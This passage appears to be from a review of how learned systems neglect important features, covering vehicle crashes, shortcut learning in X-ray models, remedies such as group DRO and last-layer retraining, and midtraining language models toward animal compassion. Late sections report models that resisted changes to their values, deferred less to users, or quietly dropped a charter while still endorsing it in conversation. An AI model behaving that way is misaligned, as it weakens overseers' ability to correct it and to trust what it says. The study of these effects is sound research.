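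The car had detected Herzberg as an object in good time but had lost the most important fact about her, that she was moving across the road. This seems to have happened mainly because of rules that engineers wrote, not anything a network had learned, so the crash is better evidence that designers can overlook a feature than that learners do. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

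A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 involved a similar loss of information. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to an engineering review commissioned by Cruise, her legs were in view of one of the car's cameras the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over would have been reasonable.

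Driverless cars now seem to be much safer for pedestrians in general than human drivers are. In a study by the robotaxi company Waymo, Kusano and colleagues (2025) reported that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians over 56.7 million miles than would be expected from human drivers. But the cars still have trouble in rarer situations. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. In one case, the car stopped and then drove round the bus.

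Investigators can follow a single crash through the software almost moment by moment, but they cannot tell how often the software handles such situations correctly, because nobody investigates uneventful trips. They also cannot replay the real crash with one feature changed, such as the presence of a crosswalk, so they have to infer from the car's records which feature made the difference. Companies can run such variations in a simulator, but the results depend on how well the simulator matches the road.

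### X-rays that revealed the hospital

Medical images make this easier to study, because researchers can run the same images through a network as often as they like. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH's. The hospital was therefore a very good clue to the diagnosis, though it isn't a sign of disease in a patient's lungs.

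The researchers measured how often a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to one without. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 93% of the time on new X-rays from the same two institutions, and about 82% of the time on X-rays from Indiana University. Someone who knew only which of the two original institutions an X-ray came from would have been right 86% of the time.

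Another network could tell the two hospitals apart almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that staff place beside the patient to show left and right, which look different at each hospital. To test whether the pneumonia network used the hospital to make its predictions, Zech and colleagues changed the proportion of pneumonia cases from each hospital in the training data. When the proportions differed more, the networks did better on new X-rays from the same hospitals but not on those from elsewhere, as one would expect if they used the hospital as a shortcut.

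A network can learn to recognise each hospital, so collecting images from more hospitals does not by itself solve the problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found the same kind of failure in networks meant to detect COVID-19 (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2021). Researchers had built many of the training sets by taking the positive and negative images from different sources.

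Later work has tried to remove such shortcuts during training. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied networks that used signs of a patient's age, sex or race when reading X-rays and were therefore less accurate for some groups. Training methods that discourage this made the networks fairer on images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, but the networks that were fairest on those images were often not the fairest at other hospitals.

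## Training image models and robots to use features a designer names

A delivery robot that has learned to avoid yellow warning signs may drive through a puddle that has no sign. Its engineers could train it on different examples, penalise it for relying on the signs, mark the water in its camera images or change its reward. Researchers have tried all of these approaches on image classifiers or robots. How well they work depends largely on what the designer knows beforehand and on whether the network already represents the neglected feature.

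### Breaking the link in the data

The most direct remedy is to collect examples in which the wanted feature appears without the one the agent might use instead, or the reverse. The engineers could put signs on some dry floors and leave some wet floors unmarked, so that a sign no longer predicts water. A few such examples can help a lot, as they did when 2% of CoinRun levels had the coin in a random place.

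Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measured the effect with three versions of Waterbirds, the collection of birds in front of land or water. The background matched the type of bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training pictures. The researchers sorted the test pictures into four groups by bird and background, and measured each network's accuracy on the group where it did worst. This worst-group accuracy was 91.9% for the network trained on the 50% version, 73.8% for the 95% version and 38.4% for the 100% version.

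The designer has to know the rival feature and be able to separate it from the wanted one. New examples can also introduce new shortcuts. If the engineers took all their pictures of unmarked puddles at night, the robot might learn to avoid water only when it is dark or there is a sign.

### Giving rare cases more weight

If the training data already contain a few exceptions, engineers can give them more weight. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it can leave large errors in a small group. Suppose 95 pictures follow the usual pattern and have an error of 0.1 each, while five exceptions have an error of 2 each. The average is (95 × 0.1 + 5 × 2) / 100 = 0.195. A change that raised the usual error to 0.3 but cut the error on exceptions to 0.5 would raise the average to 0.31, so ordinary training would not favour it.

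Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest average error. Under this method, the change would count as an improvement, because it lowers the worst group's error from 2 to 0.5. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested group DRO on Waterbirds, where only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a water bird on land, and on the photographs of celebrities with blond or dark hair. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test pictures.

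| Training | Waterbirds | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, until it fits the data | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, until it fits the data | 76.9% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, with a strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, with a strong penalty on large weights | 84.6% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% |

Group DRO did not improve hair-colour classification when training continued until the network fitted the data. A large network can get every training picture right, including the rare ones, perhaps by memorising them. The training error is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has nothing left to correct. Stopping early or penalising large weights prevents this perfect fit, so the network gets some training pictures wrong. Ordinary training then concentrates the errors in the rare groups, which explains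 its very low scores, while group DRO avoids this.

Even with a strong penalty, the network did better on its training pictures than on new ones, by 15.4 percentage points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also proposed adding C/√n to each group's error, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the engineers choose. The smallest group has 56 pictures and the largest has 3,498, so the amount added for the smallest is about 8 times as large.

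The method's main drawback is that someone has to record the group of every training picture, and the hair-colour data contain 162,770 pictures. The method also protects only the groups the designer thought of. If the engineers sort their pictures by water and signs, group DRO will not detect a network that fails only on carpet.

### Retraining only the last layer

Networks that seem to ignore a feature have often learned it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues took the network trained without any birds on the wrong background and tested it on pictures with the background replaced by plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The original network could tell the birds apart, but it gave the background too much weight when there was one.

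The network may have already learned about birds from the large collection of photographs it was first trained on, so the researchers also trained networks from scratch. They used pictures arranged like dominoes, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress, on the bottom. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks used only the digit and got every mismatched picture in the worst group wrong. But the researchers could still tell coats from dresses with high accuracy using the networks' activity.

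Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, changes only the last layer, which weights the network's features and adds them up to produce an answer. The researchers first train a network in the ordinary way. They then replace its last layer and train only the new one, on a small set in which every group is equally common. This takes only minutes even for large collections of pictures.

On the standard version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% the researchers list for group DRO. For hair colour, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. The average fell because the shortcut usually gives the right answer in pictures like the training ones.

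A new last layer cannot use information that the earlier layers have lost. When the bottom half of the domino showed a car or a truck, the researchers could not recover the vehicle well if the digit always matched the label, but they could if it matched in only 99% of the pictures. A few exceptions may be enough for a network to represent a feature, even if they are too few to make it rely on the feature.

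The method was also less effective at getting a network to classify objects by shape instead of texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on pictures with altered textures. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of answers that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on the altered pictures raised that share to 81.4%, but that network classified only 60.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.0% for the original network.

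### When the features are mixed together

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the harmless cases in the training data had a coloured patch stuck to the skin near the lesion, and none of the cancers did. To create the missing group, they pasted patches into some pictures of cancers.

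| Test pictures | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer without a patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Cancer with a patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Harmless without a patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Harmless with a patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The retrained network missed far fewer cancers but raised many more false alarms when there was no patch. It still did better on pictures with patches, whether or not they showed cancer. This may be because pasted patches look different from real ones, in which case the researchers' balanced set would have contained a new shortcut.

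Le and colleagues examined which parts of the picture activated individual units in the network. Some units responded to the lesion and others to the patch, but some responded to the lesion only until a patch appeared, and then to the patch. If a unit added the two signals, a new last layer could subtract the patch signal by using another unit that responds only to patches. But a unit that stops responding to the lesion loses that information, and no choice of weight can restore it. The researchers caution that their activation maps may not be accurate enough to be conclusive.

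*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to address both the rival feature and the wanted one. In a simplified model where each group forms a bell-shaped cluster, the worst group's error depends on one term for each feature. Each term combines how strongly the feature separates the clusters with how closely the classifier follows it. Training has to reduce the rival feature's term and increase the wanted feature's term, so getting the robot to disregard signs will not help much if it can barely detect water.

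### Why retraining works without balanced data

Last-layer retraining sometimes helps even when the new data seems as unbalanced as the old. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that their measurements did not support their initial hypothesis, that retraining finds a better boundary between the classes because the network hasn't yet memorised the new examples.

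They then varied the ratio of rare to common cases between 0.05 and 1, separately for the original training and the retraining, while keeping the amount of data the same. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only if the retraining data were better balanced. Methods that seemed to work without balancing the groups had balanced them indirectly. For example, one earlier study had retrained on Waterbirds' validation set, which is better balanced than its training set.

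Another method, automatic feature reweighting, weights each example in the retraining set in proportion to:

e^(−γp)

Here p is the probability that the original network gave to the right answer, and γ is a number the engineers choose. If γ is 5, an example with p = 0.15 gets about 55 times the weight of one with p = 0.95, since e^(5 × 0.8) ≈ 55. Exceptions to the shortcut tend to have a low p, so they count for more even though nobody has labelled them as exceptions. But a picture with the wrong label would also have a low p, and Waterbirds is known to contain some mislabelled pictures. Hill and colleagues also found that, on a test with pairs of sentences, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

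### Penalising the wrong reasons

A designer can also tell the network directly which parts of the input to disregard. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, called the loss:

L = error on the answers + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd g_nd)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

A_nd is 1 if the designer has marked input d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The gradient g_nd measures how much a small change in that input would change the sum of the log probabilities the network gives to the possible answers. The last term is an ordinary penalty on the network's weights θᵢ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

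The effect is easiest to see in a model that outputs a weighted sum of two inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose x₁ is 1 if the floor is wet, x₂ is 1 if there is a sign, and the two are identical throughout training. If the right output for a wet floor is 2, any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit the data. Among these, an ordinary penalty favours the pair with the smallest w₁² + w₂², which makes both weights 1.

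The gradient for the sign is just w₂. If the engineers mark the sign as irrelevant, training therefore minimises w₁² + (1 + λ)w₂². Substituting 2 − w₂ for w₁ and setting the derivative to zero gives:

−2(2 − w₂) + 2(1 + λ)w₂ = 0

w₂ = 2 / (2 + λ)

With λ = 8, w₂ falls to 0.2 and w₁ rises to 1.8. The output for a puddle without a sign rises from 1 to 1.8, and the output for a sign on a dry floor falls from 1 to 0.2. The model's outputs in training do not change. The penalty never removes the sign's influence completely, but the engineers can make it as small as they like by increasing λ.

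In one experiment, Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. In training, the square's shade depended on the digit, but in the test it was random. An ordinary network was right on 55% of the test pictures, compared with 96% when trained and tested on digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised its accuracy to about 96%.

The designer may not have to mark every example. In a toy problem with two rules that both worked, marking about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, made a network switch from one rule to the other. Marking 50 was enough if every training batch included some of them. Good marks can also reduce the number of training examples a network needs. When everything except the pixels for one rule was marked as irrelevant, a network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000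 without marks.

Choosing the strength of the penalty is harder. Engineers normally try several values and compare accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, models that use it will score better. Ross and colleagues suggest making the penalty and the error on the answers about equally large.

When nobody knows which inputs to mark, the researchers train one network, mark the inputs it is most sensitive to, and train another that has to rely on other inputs. An expert can then choose between the networks. In the digit experiment, the second network avoided the squares, but some later networks used them again.

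This kind of penalty can only reduce how much a network relies on an input. Ross and colleagues mention a real model for pneumonia patients that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, because patients with asthma had received better care. Marking asthma as irrelevant would stop this mistake, but doctors would want the model to treat asthma as a sign of higher risk.

### Whether a better explanation means a better model

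The penalty acts on gradients, and researchers often use the same gradients to draw saliency maps. A network might therefore learn to produce a better map while still using the wrong feature. This can't happen in the model with two inputs, because its gradient is the weight. But a neural network's output can stay flat when the sign input is near 0 or near 1 and jump somewhere in between. The gradient for that input is then zero in every training example, even though putting up a sign changes the output.

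In Ross and colleagues' digit test, accuracy held up when the squares' shades changed, which is good evidence that their penalty did more than improve the map. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested methods that use experts' marks to correct what a network responds to. These methods improved accuracy when conditions changed, but how far a network's saliency map moved towards the marked features was a poor guide to how well the network generalized.

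Viviano and colleagues suggest that poor generalization may not always be caused by something in one part of the image. If one hospital's X-rays are slightly brighter all over, for example, no mask can cover the difference without also covering the lungs. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), a follow-up to the work of Ross and colleagues, also cites evidence that some explanation methods hardly respond to meaningful changes in a model, while others respond to meaningless ones. A corrected map is therefore not enough to show that a penalty has worked, and it is still necessary to change the rival feature and see whether the model's answer changes.

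Instead of penalising a network, a designer can give it explanations as extra data, but these may not help, since the network may process them like any other input. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) describes an artificial task with one feature that determined the answer and a weaker feature that was sometimes correlated with the first. Explanations that identified the first feature did not help the model to use it, even when the two features were uncorrelated. Fuller explanations did help, and 5,000 training examples were enough for the model to learn to interpret them almost perfectly.

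### Showing a robot where people look

Robots have the further problem that most of a camera picture is irrelevant to the task. In *ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024), an annotator clicks on the things that matter for a task, such as a drawer handle and the robot's gripper, and a program puts a soft-edged spot around each click.

The researchers used a few of these maps to train a network that predicts maps for new pictures. They trained a second network to represent pictures and maps together by giving it a quarter of the patches from each pair and having it fill in the rest. They then froze the second network and trained a controller to choose the robot's movements from that network's output.

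They tested the method on a real robot arm, with ten demonstrations and ten annotated pictures for each of four tasks. The arm succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts with the maps and 14 of 40 without. The largest gain was in putting an apple in a bowl, which rose from 1 success in 10 attempts to 6 in 10. Ten attempts are too few to say much about a single task, but the overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance variation between attempts.

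In simulation, they compared several ways of giving the maps to a convolutional network, averaged over four tasks.

| Input to the network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Camera picture | 46% |
| Map only | 5% |
| Camera picture darkened outside the marked areas | 36% |
| Camera picture with the map as an extra input | 58% |

Darkening the parts of each picture that annotators had not marked made the robot perform worse than giving it no maps. The researchers suggest that the darkened pictures may be too similar for the network to tell apart. The maps helped more when they served as a hint and the rest of the picture stayed visible.

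With a transformer, success rose from 48% to 65%. It still reached 57% when the researchers used the maps only to train the representation and then removed them, much as a trainer using fading eventually removes the colour. Estimates of depth or surface direction did not help when used in place of the maps, so the benefit did not come simply from having an extra input.

The human marks included the drawer handle and the place where the robot's arm had to go. A ready-made network trained to find conspicuous objects picked out the arm but missed both of these.

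All these tasks already depended on what people marked. The maps helped the robot find a handle it had to pull anyway. Marking puddles in the delivery robot's pictures would probably help it represent water, but if its reward still didn't depend on water, it would have no reason to go around the puddles.

### Teaching a robot a missing feature

A designer can also make a robot's reward depend on the neglected feature. Many robots calculate reward as a weighted sum of features:

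R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …

Here s is the robot's situation, each φ measures one feature of it, and each θ is the weight of that feature. Suppose a robot arm's features are the length of its path and its height above the table. When it carries coffee over a laptop, its owner pushes it aside. The robot can adjust its weights to fit the push, but because it has no feature for the laptop, it may wrongly infer that its owner likes long paths.

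In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) had the robot detect when none of its features explained a person's correction well, and then ask the person to teach it the missing feature. The person guides the arm from a position where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak. The researchers call this movement a feature trace.

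The person does not have to say how strong the feature is at any point, since the order is enough. For an earlier situation s and a later one s′ on the same trace, a network learns a feature φ for which this probability is high:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

A trace with 20 positions contains 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of positions, so a few movements provide a lot of training data. The robot then adds the new feature to its reward and learns how much weight to give it from the person's corrections.

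In experiments with a robot arm, rewards learned this way generalized better and took less data than rewards learned from demonstrations of the whole task. A demonstration doesn't show why a person takes a detour, so a robot could mistake the reason. A trace isolates the reason, provided the person varies nothing else. If the laptop is always at the edge of the table, the robot might learn to avoid the edge instead of the laptop. Liang and colleagues point out that clicking on a picture is also easier for people than thinking about features in the abstract.

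An engineer could push the delivery robot from the middle of a puddle to dry floor several times, with and without a sign nearby. Unlike a map of where people look, the new feature would become part of the reward and give the robot an incentive to avoid the water. But the engineer would have to know that water was the problem, and the robot's camera would have to detect the water.

### Selecting parts of a scene with language

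In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) used a language model to select relevant features instead of leaving that to the designer. A user describes a task in ordinary language, perhaps incompletely. The language model selects the features of the scene that are relevant to the task, and the program hides the others. The robot then learns to imitate a few demonstrations using only the features that remain.

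In simulated tasks, the method chose features similar to those that people chose, in much less time. The robots also generalized better when the demonstrations contained misleading correlations. For instance, if the person giving the demonstrations always picks up a red bowl, a robot that cannot see colour has to learn to pick up bowls rather than red objects. The researchers also used the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm.

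With this approach, the language model has to determine what is relevant, instead of the robot. If a model is asked what matters for taking a parcel to room 12, it might list the parcel, the doors and the room numbers but leave out the floor. The robot could not then avoid water on the floor, even if the demonstrations showed it how. The tests of language models in kitchens and offices suggest that also asking about hazards would make such omissions less likely. Liang and colleagues' result with darkened pictures is another reason to be careful about hiding things, although their masks covered parts of a picture and were not based on language.

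### Learning what people find similar

All the methods so far deal with one feature or one task at a time. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make a vision model's similarity judgments as a whole more like those of humans. In effect, this uses training to give the network something like Quine's spacing of qualities.

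They used people's answers to odd-one-out questions like those that Du and colleagues put to models. A common model of such choices starts with a similarity score for each pair. For objects a, b and c, the probability of choosing c is:

P(c is the odd one out) = e^s(a,b) / (e^s(a,b) + e^s(a,c) + e^s(b,c))

If a and b have a similarity of 3 and the other two pairs have a similarity of 1, people should choose c about 79% of the time.

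There are too few human answers to retrain a large vision model directly. The researchers therefore adjusted one model to imitate the answers and used it to produce similar judgements about a much larger set of pictures. They then fine-tuned other models on those judgements. These models' judgements matched people's more closely, both on fine distinctions, such as between breeds of dog, and on broad ones, such as between animals and tools. The models also did better on several other tasks, including some in which the test pictures differed from the training pictures.

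This suggests that a general human bias can improve generalization without anyone naming the shortcuts beforehand. But it gives the designer little control over any particular feature. Shown pictures of a dry corridor, a wet corridor and a kitchen, most people would probably pick the kitchen as the odd one out. Training on that answer would push the two corridors closer together in the model, when the robot's engineers want them further apart. People would judge the same pictures differently if asked where they might slip.

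### What invariance costs

Many methods for making robots reliable train them to respond the same way when something irrelevant changes. Engineers might vary the colours and lighting at random, or use a method like Zhang and colleagues', which trained an agent to ignore clouds and weather on a simulated highway. Such training can also teach a network to ignore differences that matter, such as whether a floor is wet or dry.

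That can make the neglect harder to repair. If the engineers later add a penalty for driving through water, the robot needs to tell wet floors from dry ones. If both produce the same activity in the network, retraining only the last layer cannot separate them, so the engineers have to retrain the earlier layers too. The same difficulty affected the agent that did badly on a second combination lock after compressing what it knew about the first.

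Huang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Generalizable Agents via Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation*, compared several methods on simulated walking, running and object-turning tasks. They tested the agents with new backgrounds, which an agent should ignore, and with changes to the robot's body, which it should adjust to. The table gives the total reward over five tasks.

| Method | New backgrounds | New bodies, within the training range | New bodies, outside the training range |
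|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance method of Zhang and colleagues | 3,040 | 1,115 | 1,051 |
| Random variation of the surroundings | 3,092 | 1,632 | 1,470 |
| AMBS, a newer invariance method | 3,735 | 1,976 | 1,858 |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 3,930 | 2,273 | 2,253 |

The method of Zhang and colleagues did about as well as random variation when only the background changed, but much worse when the body changed, as one would expect if it had discarded information about the body. AMBS did better than random variation in both cases, so an invariance method does not have to discard everything that might matter.

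Huang and colleagues' own method tries to separate the effects of features that happen to occur together, rather than make the agent ignore anything. In their example, a robot learns to lift objects, and the heavy ones are usually lower down. The robot may then adjust its force based on an object's vertical position instead of its weight.

To prevent this, the method trains a classifier to tell the training environments apart and uses a saliency map to find the features it relies on, which must be the ones that differ between environments. It then weights the training examples to make those features as independent of the others as possible. In one sample, a simulated robot had fallen over in four pictures with one background and two with another. After weighting, each background counted as having about three falls, so the background no longer predicted a fall.

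The method requires training environments where the important feature varies, and it works less well if the camera can't detect the change. It also can't make a wet floor matter when the reward is the same on wet and dry floors.

### What the designer has to know beforehand

These methods ask for very different kinds of knowledge, which often decides which of them engineers can use.

| Method | What the designer must know or supply |
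|---|---|
| New examples | The rival feature, and a way to separate it from the wanted one |
| Group DRO | The group of every training example |
| Last-layer retraining | The groups in a small, balanced set |
| Explanation penalty | Which inputs are irrelevant, in at least some examples |
| Maps of where people look | Where the relevant things are in a few pictures |
| Feature traces | Which feature is missing, and situations where it is strong or weak |
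| Language-guided selection | A description of the task |
| Human similarity judgements | Nothing about the particular feature |

Engineers who know that the robot follows warning signs can take new pictures, balance the groups or penalise sensitivity to signs. If they know only that it ignores water, marking the water or teaching it as a feature makes more sense. If a probe can distinguish wet floors from dry ones using the network's activity, retraining the last layer on a small balanced set takes little compute, so it is worth trying first. If the probe cannot, the engineers will have to change what the earlier layers learn.

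Kirichenko and colleagues note that almost all methods for dealing with shortcuts, including those that train without group labels, use labelled groups to choose their settings. As with spectral decoupling, published scores therefore probably overstate how well these methods would work for a designer who doesn't know which features the system is ignoring.

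## Training language models to weigh a neglected consideration

Engineers usually have to use pictures or movements to show an image model or a robot which feature to use. With a language model, they can describe the feature in words, and the model often knows about it already. The AI travel agents that booked bullfights booked fewer harmful trips once their instructions mentioned animals, so they had some idea of which trips harm animals. It is harder to train a model to give that harm some weight when nobody mentions it.

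Animal welfare suits experiments on this problem because developers have done little to train models on it. Researchers can therefore see more clearly the effect of any training they add.

### Compassion from invented documents

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried midtraining, which is further training on ordinary documents, usually between a model's first training and its training as an assistant. They hoped a model would absorb an attitude from documents much as it absorbs facts, and apply it more widely than if it had only learned to answer certain questions.

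Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about 3,000 documents from a template. For each document, a program picked at random from 50 institutions, 40 subject areas, eight document types (such as policy memos and news articles) and seven styles of argument (such as economic efficiency). The template also included a claim, attributed to researchers at Berkeley, that empathy for animals and other non-humans arises on its own in AI systems trained to be good assistants.

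The documents linked concern for animals with success and contained no commands to care about animals. In one invented memo, city planning that takes wildlife into account has better long-term results. Brazilek and Tidmarsh varied the subject but repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations", so that the model would connect welfare with good results in any field. In a separate experiment, documents that described AI assistants as compassionate raised a model's score more than documents about animal welfare that never mentioned AI. The model may have learned what sort of character an assistant has and then behaved accordingly.

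For comparison, they trained a second copy of the model on a similar number of questions and answers. One AI played a user and asked questions, for instance whether yaks on organic farms are more likely to suffer brutal treatment, and another gave compassionate answers. Both copies started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained as an assistant. So in this comparison the documents came after assistant training, although midtraining normally comes before it.

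### The ANIMA test

Brazilek and Tidmarsh measured the result with their own test, Animal Norms In Moral Assessment (ANIMA). In one of its 26 questions, a city wants to move a colony of foxes out of a park. In another, a biologist asks whether to bring newly discovered deep-sea creatures back to the laboratory. The 13 criteria include whether the answer considers the animals' interests, suggests less harmful alternatives and admits uncertainty. A language model marks each answer as a pass or fail on the criteria that apply to that question, and the score is the average.

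They tested both copies before and after further training on general questions and answers that had nothing to do with animals.

| Unrelated training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The paper claims in its list of contributions that the gains "survive subsequent conventional fine-tuning", and a forum post about the work is titled *Document tuning instills durable animal compassion in LLMs*. But the abstract reports that the advantage disappears after 5,000 examples, and the table supports this.

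But the lost advantage was relative to training on the questions and answers, so the documents may still have had some effect. In another comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of the model on the animal documents and another on similar documents about urban density, then trained both on about 5,000 unrelated examples. The first copy scored 55.7% on ANIMA and the second 44.8%.

It is hard to say how much of the original effect lasted, because the paper gives no score for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before any of this training. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* gives the unmodified model 0.555 out of 1, but on a different version of the test that may not be comparable. If the model would have scored about the same on the original test, then training on questions and answers lowered its score, and the unrelated training brought both copies back to roughly where they started. The urban density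 documents could also have lowered the score. Something similar happened in *Assert, don't describe*, where fine-tuning Llama on 100 short passages in favour of animal welfare left it below its starting score, perhaps because such a narrow set of texts displaced a broader disposition.

### How far to trust the 36-point gap

The copy trained on documents received about 5.12 million tokens, or pieces of text, about compassion, while the copy trained on questions and answers received only 0.19 million. This is partly because training on questions and answers usually corrects the model only on the answers, which averaged 74 tokens, while training on documents corrects it on every token. Brazilek and Tidmarsh therefore present the result as a comparison of two whole procedures. It cannot show that training on documents works better than training on questions and answers, because the first copy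 received 27 times as much relevant text.

The questions were also leading, as in the yak example, and this might have weakened what the model learned from the answers. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh reworded the questions neutrally, the model trained on documents still scored 7 points higher.

They developed ANIMA alongside the training method and chose questions about situations that the documents did not cover, which makes memorized answers less useful. But people who revise a test and a training method together can easily, even unintentionally, end up with a test that suits the method.

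The choice of grader is a more serious problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, and nobody had checked its grades against those of human experts. To judge whether one answer showed humility, it went through a list of suitable phrases, including "based on current evidence". A model trained on thousands of Gemini's documents might use such phrases more often without giving animals any more weight.

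One of the paper's results fits this worry. Using documents written from the same template, the model trained on 1,000 documents by Gemini scored 46.7%, compared with 37.3% for documents by Grok 4 Fast and 38.4% for documents by Claude Haiku 4.5. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini's broad training made its documents better, but the grader may have given higher scores to a style like its own. They trained only one model in each condition.

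An ANIMA score also partly reflects how well a model answers questions of any kind. The version of Llama without assistant training scored about 10%, and ordinary training in answering questions raised this to between 17% and 20%. But both copies in the main comparison passed all the control questions, which concern things nobody regards as sentient, so neither had simply learned to express concern about everything.

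### Noticing animals or reasoning about them

The travel agents failed to consider animals when nobody had mentioned their welfare. The UK AI Security Institute's *ANIMA* page describes ANIMA as a test of the quality of a model's moral reasoning about animal welfare, so it mostly doesn't measure whether a model considers animals unprompted. The question about foxes, for example, already draws the model's attention to the animals, as do the tests of moral sensitivity that ask for a list of relevant features.

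In one of the more demanding questions, a farmer wants help scheduling a pesticide spray on 1,200 acres of corn and mentions only the weather, the crews and the rules. One criterion, "contextual welfare salience", is whether the answer brings up large-scale harm to animals when the user hasn't mentioned it. The model trained on documents did slightly worse on this criterion than the model trained on questions and answers, but better at considering indirect effects, the scale of a harm and uncertainty.

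The higher score is therefore poor evidence that the documents taught the model to notice animals unprompted. The test also covered only written answers. A model that writes well about foxes could still book tickets to a bullfight, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh did not test this model with booking tools.

### From animals to people

Compassion for people also seemed to increase, although the documents never mentioned it. On a separate 15-question test, models trained on the animal documents scored higher than models trained on the urban density documents, before and after ordinary training. One question came from someone who wanted to stop a homeless person from asking for money outside the office, and an answer earned a point for showing concern for the homeless person.

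If the result holds up, the model learned something more general than a link between animals and kind words. But the test was short, and only some of its questions were about compassion. The models had received so little training in answering questions that they often drifted into gibberish. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that one set of documents may also have improved general question-answering more than the other.

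The documents may also have had unwelcome effects. The models trained on them deferred less to users and were more reluctant to accept changes to their values. They also gave less practical advice on ANIMA than the models trained on urban density. Scores on standard tests of power-seeking, willingness to accept correction and resistance to manipulation did not change significantly.

### Larger models and longer training

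Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested midtraining with up to a billion tokens on models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice.

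These examples fit either motive, just as CoinRun's training levels did not show whether to go right or go to the coin. When the two motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time if the documents were about profit. Documents can therefore give a model a bias that the examples do not.

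However, the bias was easy to overturn. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones where the dispatcher broke the charter to save money, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite having trained on 190 million tokens about it. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels had helped the designers. In both cases, a few examples that separated the two motives had more effect than the many that fit both.

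In conversation, the model recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so someone who tested it only by asking questions would not have noticed the change.

The researchers also tested whether documents can teach rules that the examples never show. This time, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model complied with the other two 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. A model with 27 billion parameters complied 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without them. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked cases of these two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions, so part of the improvement came from the worked cases.

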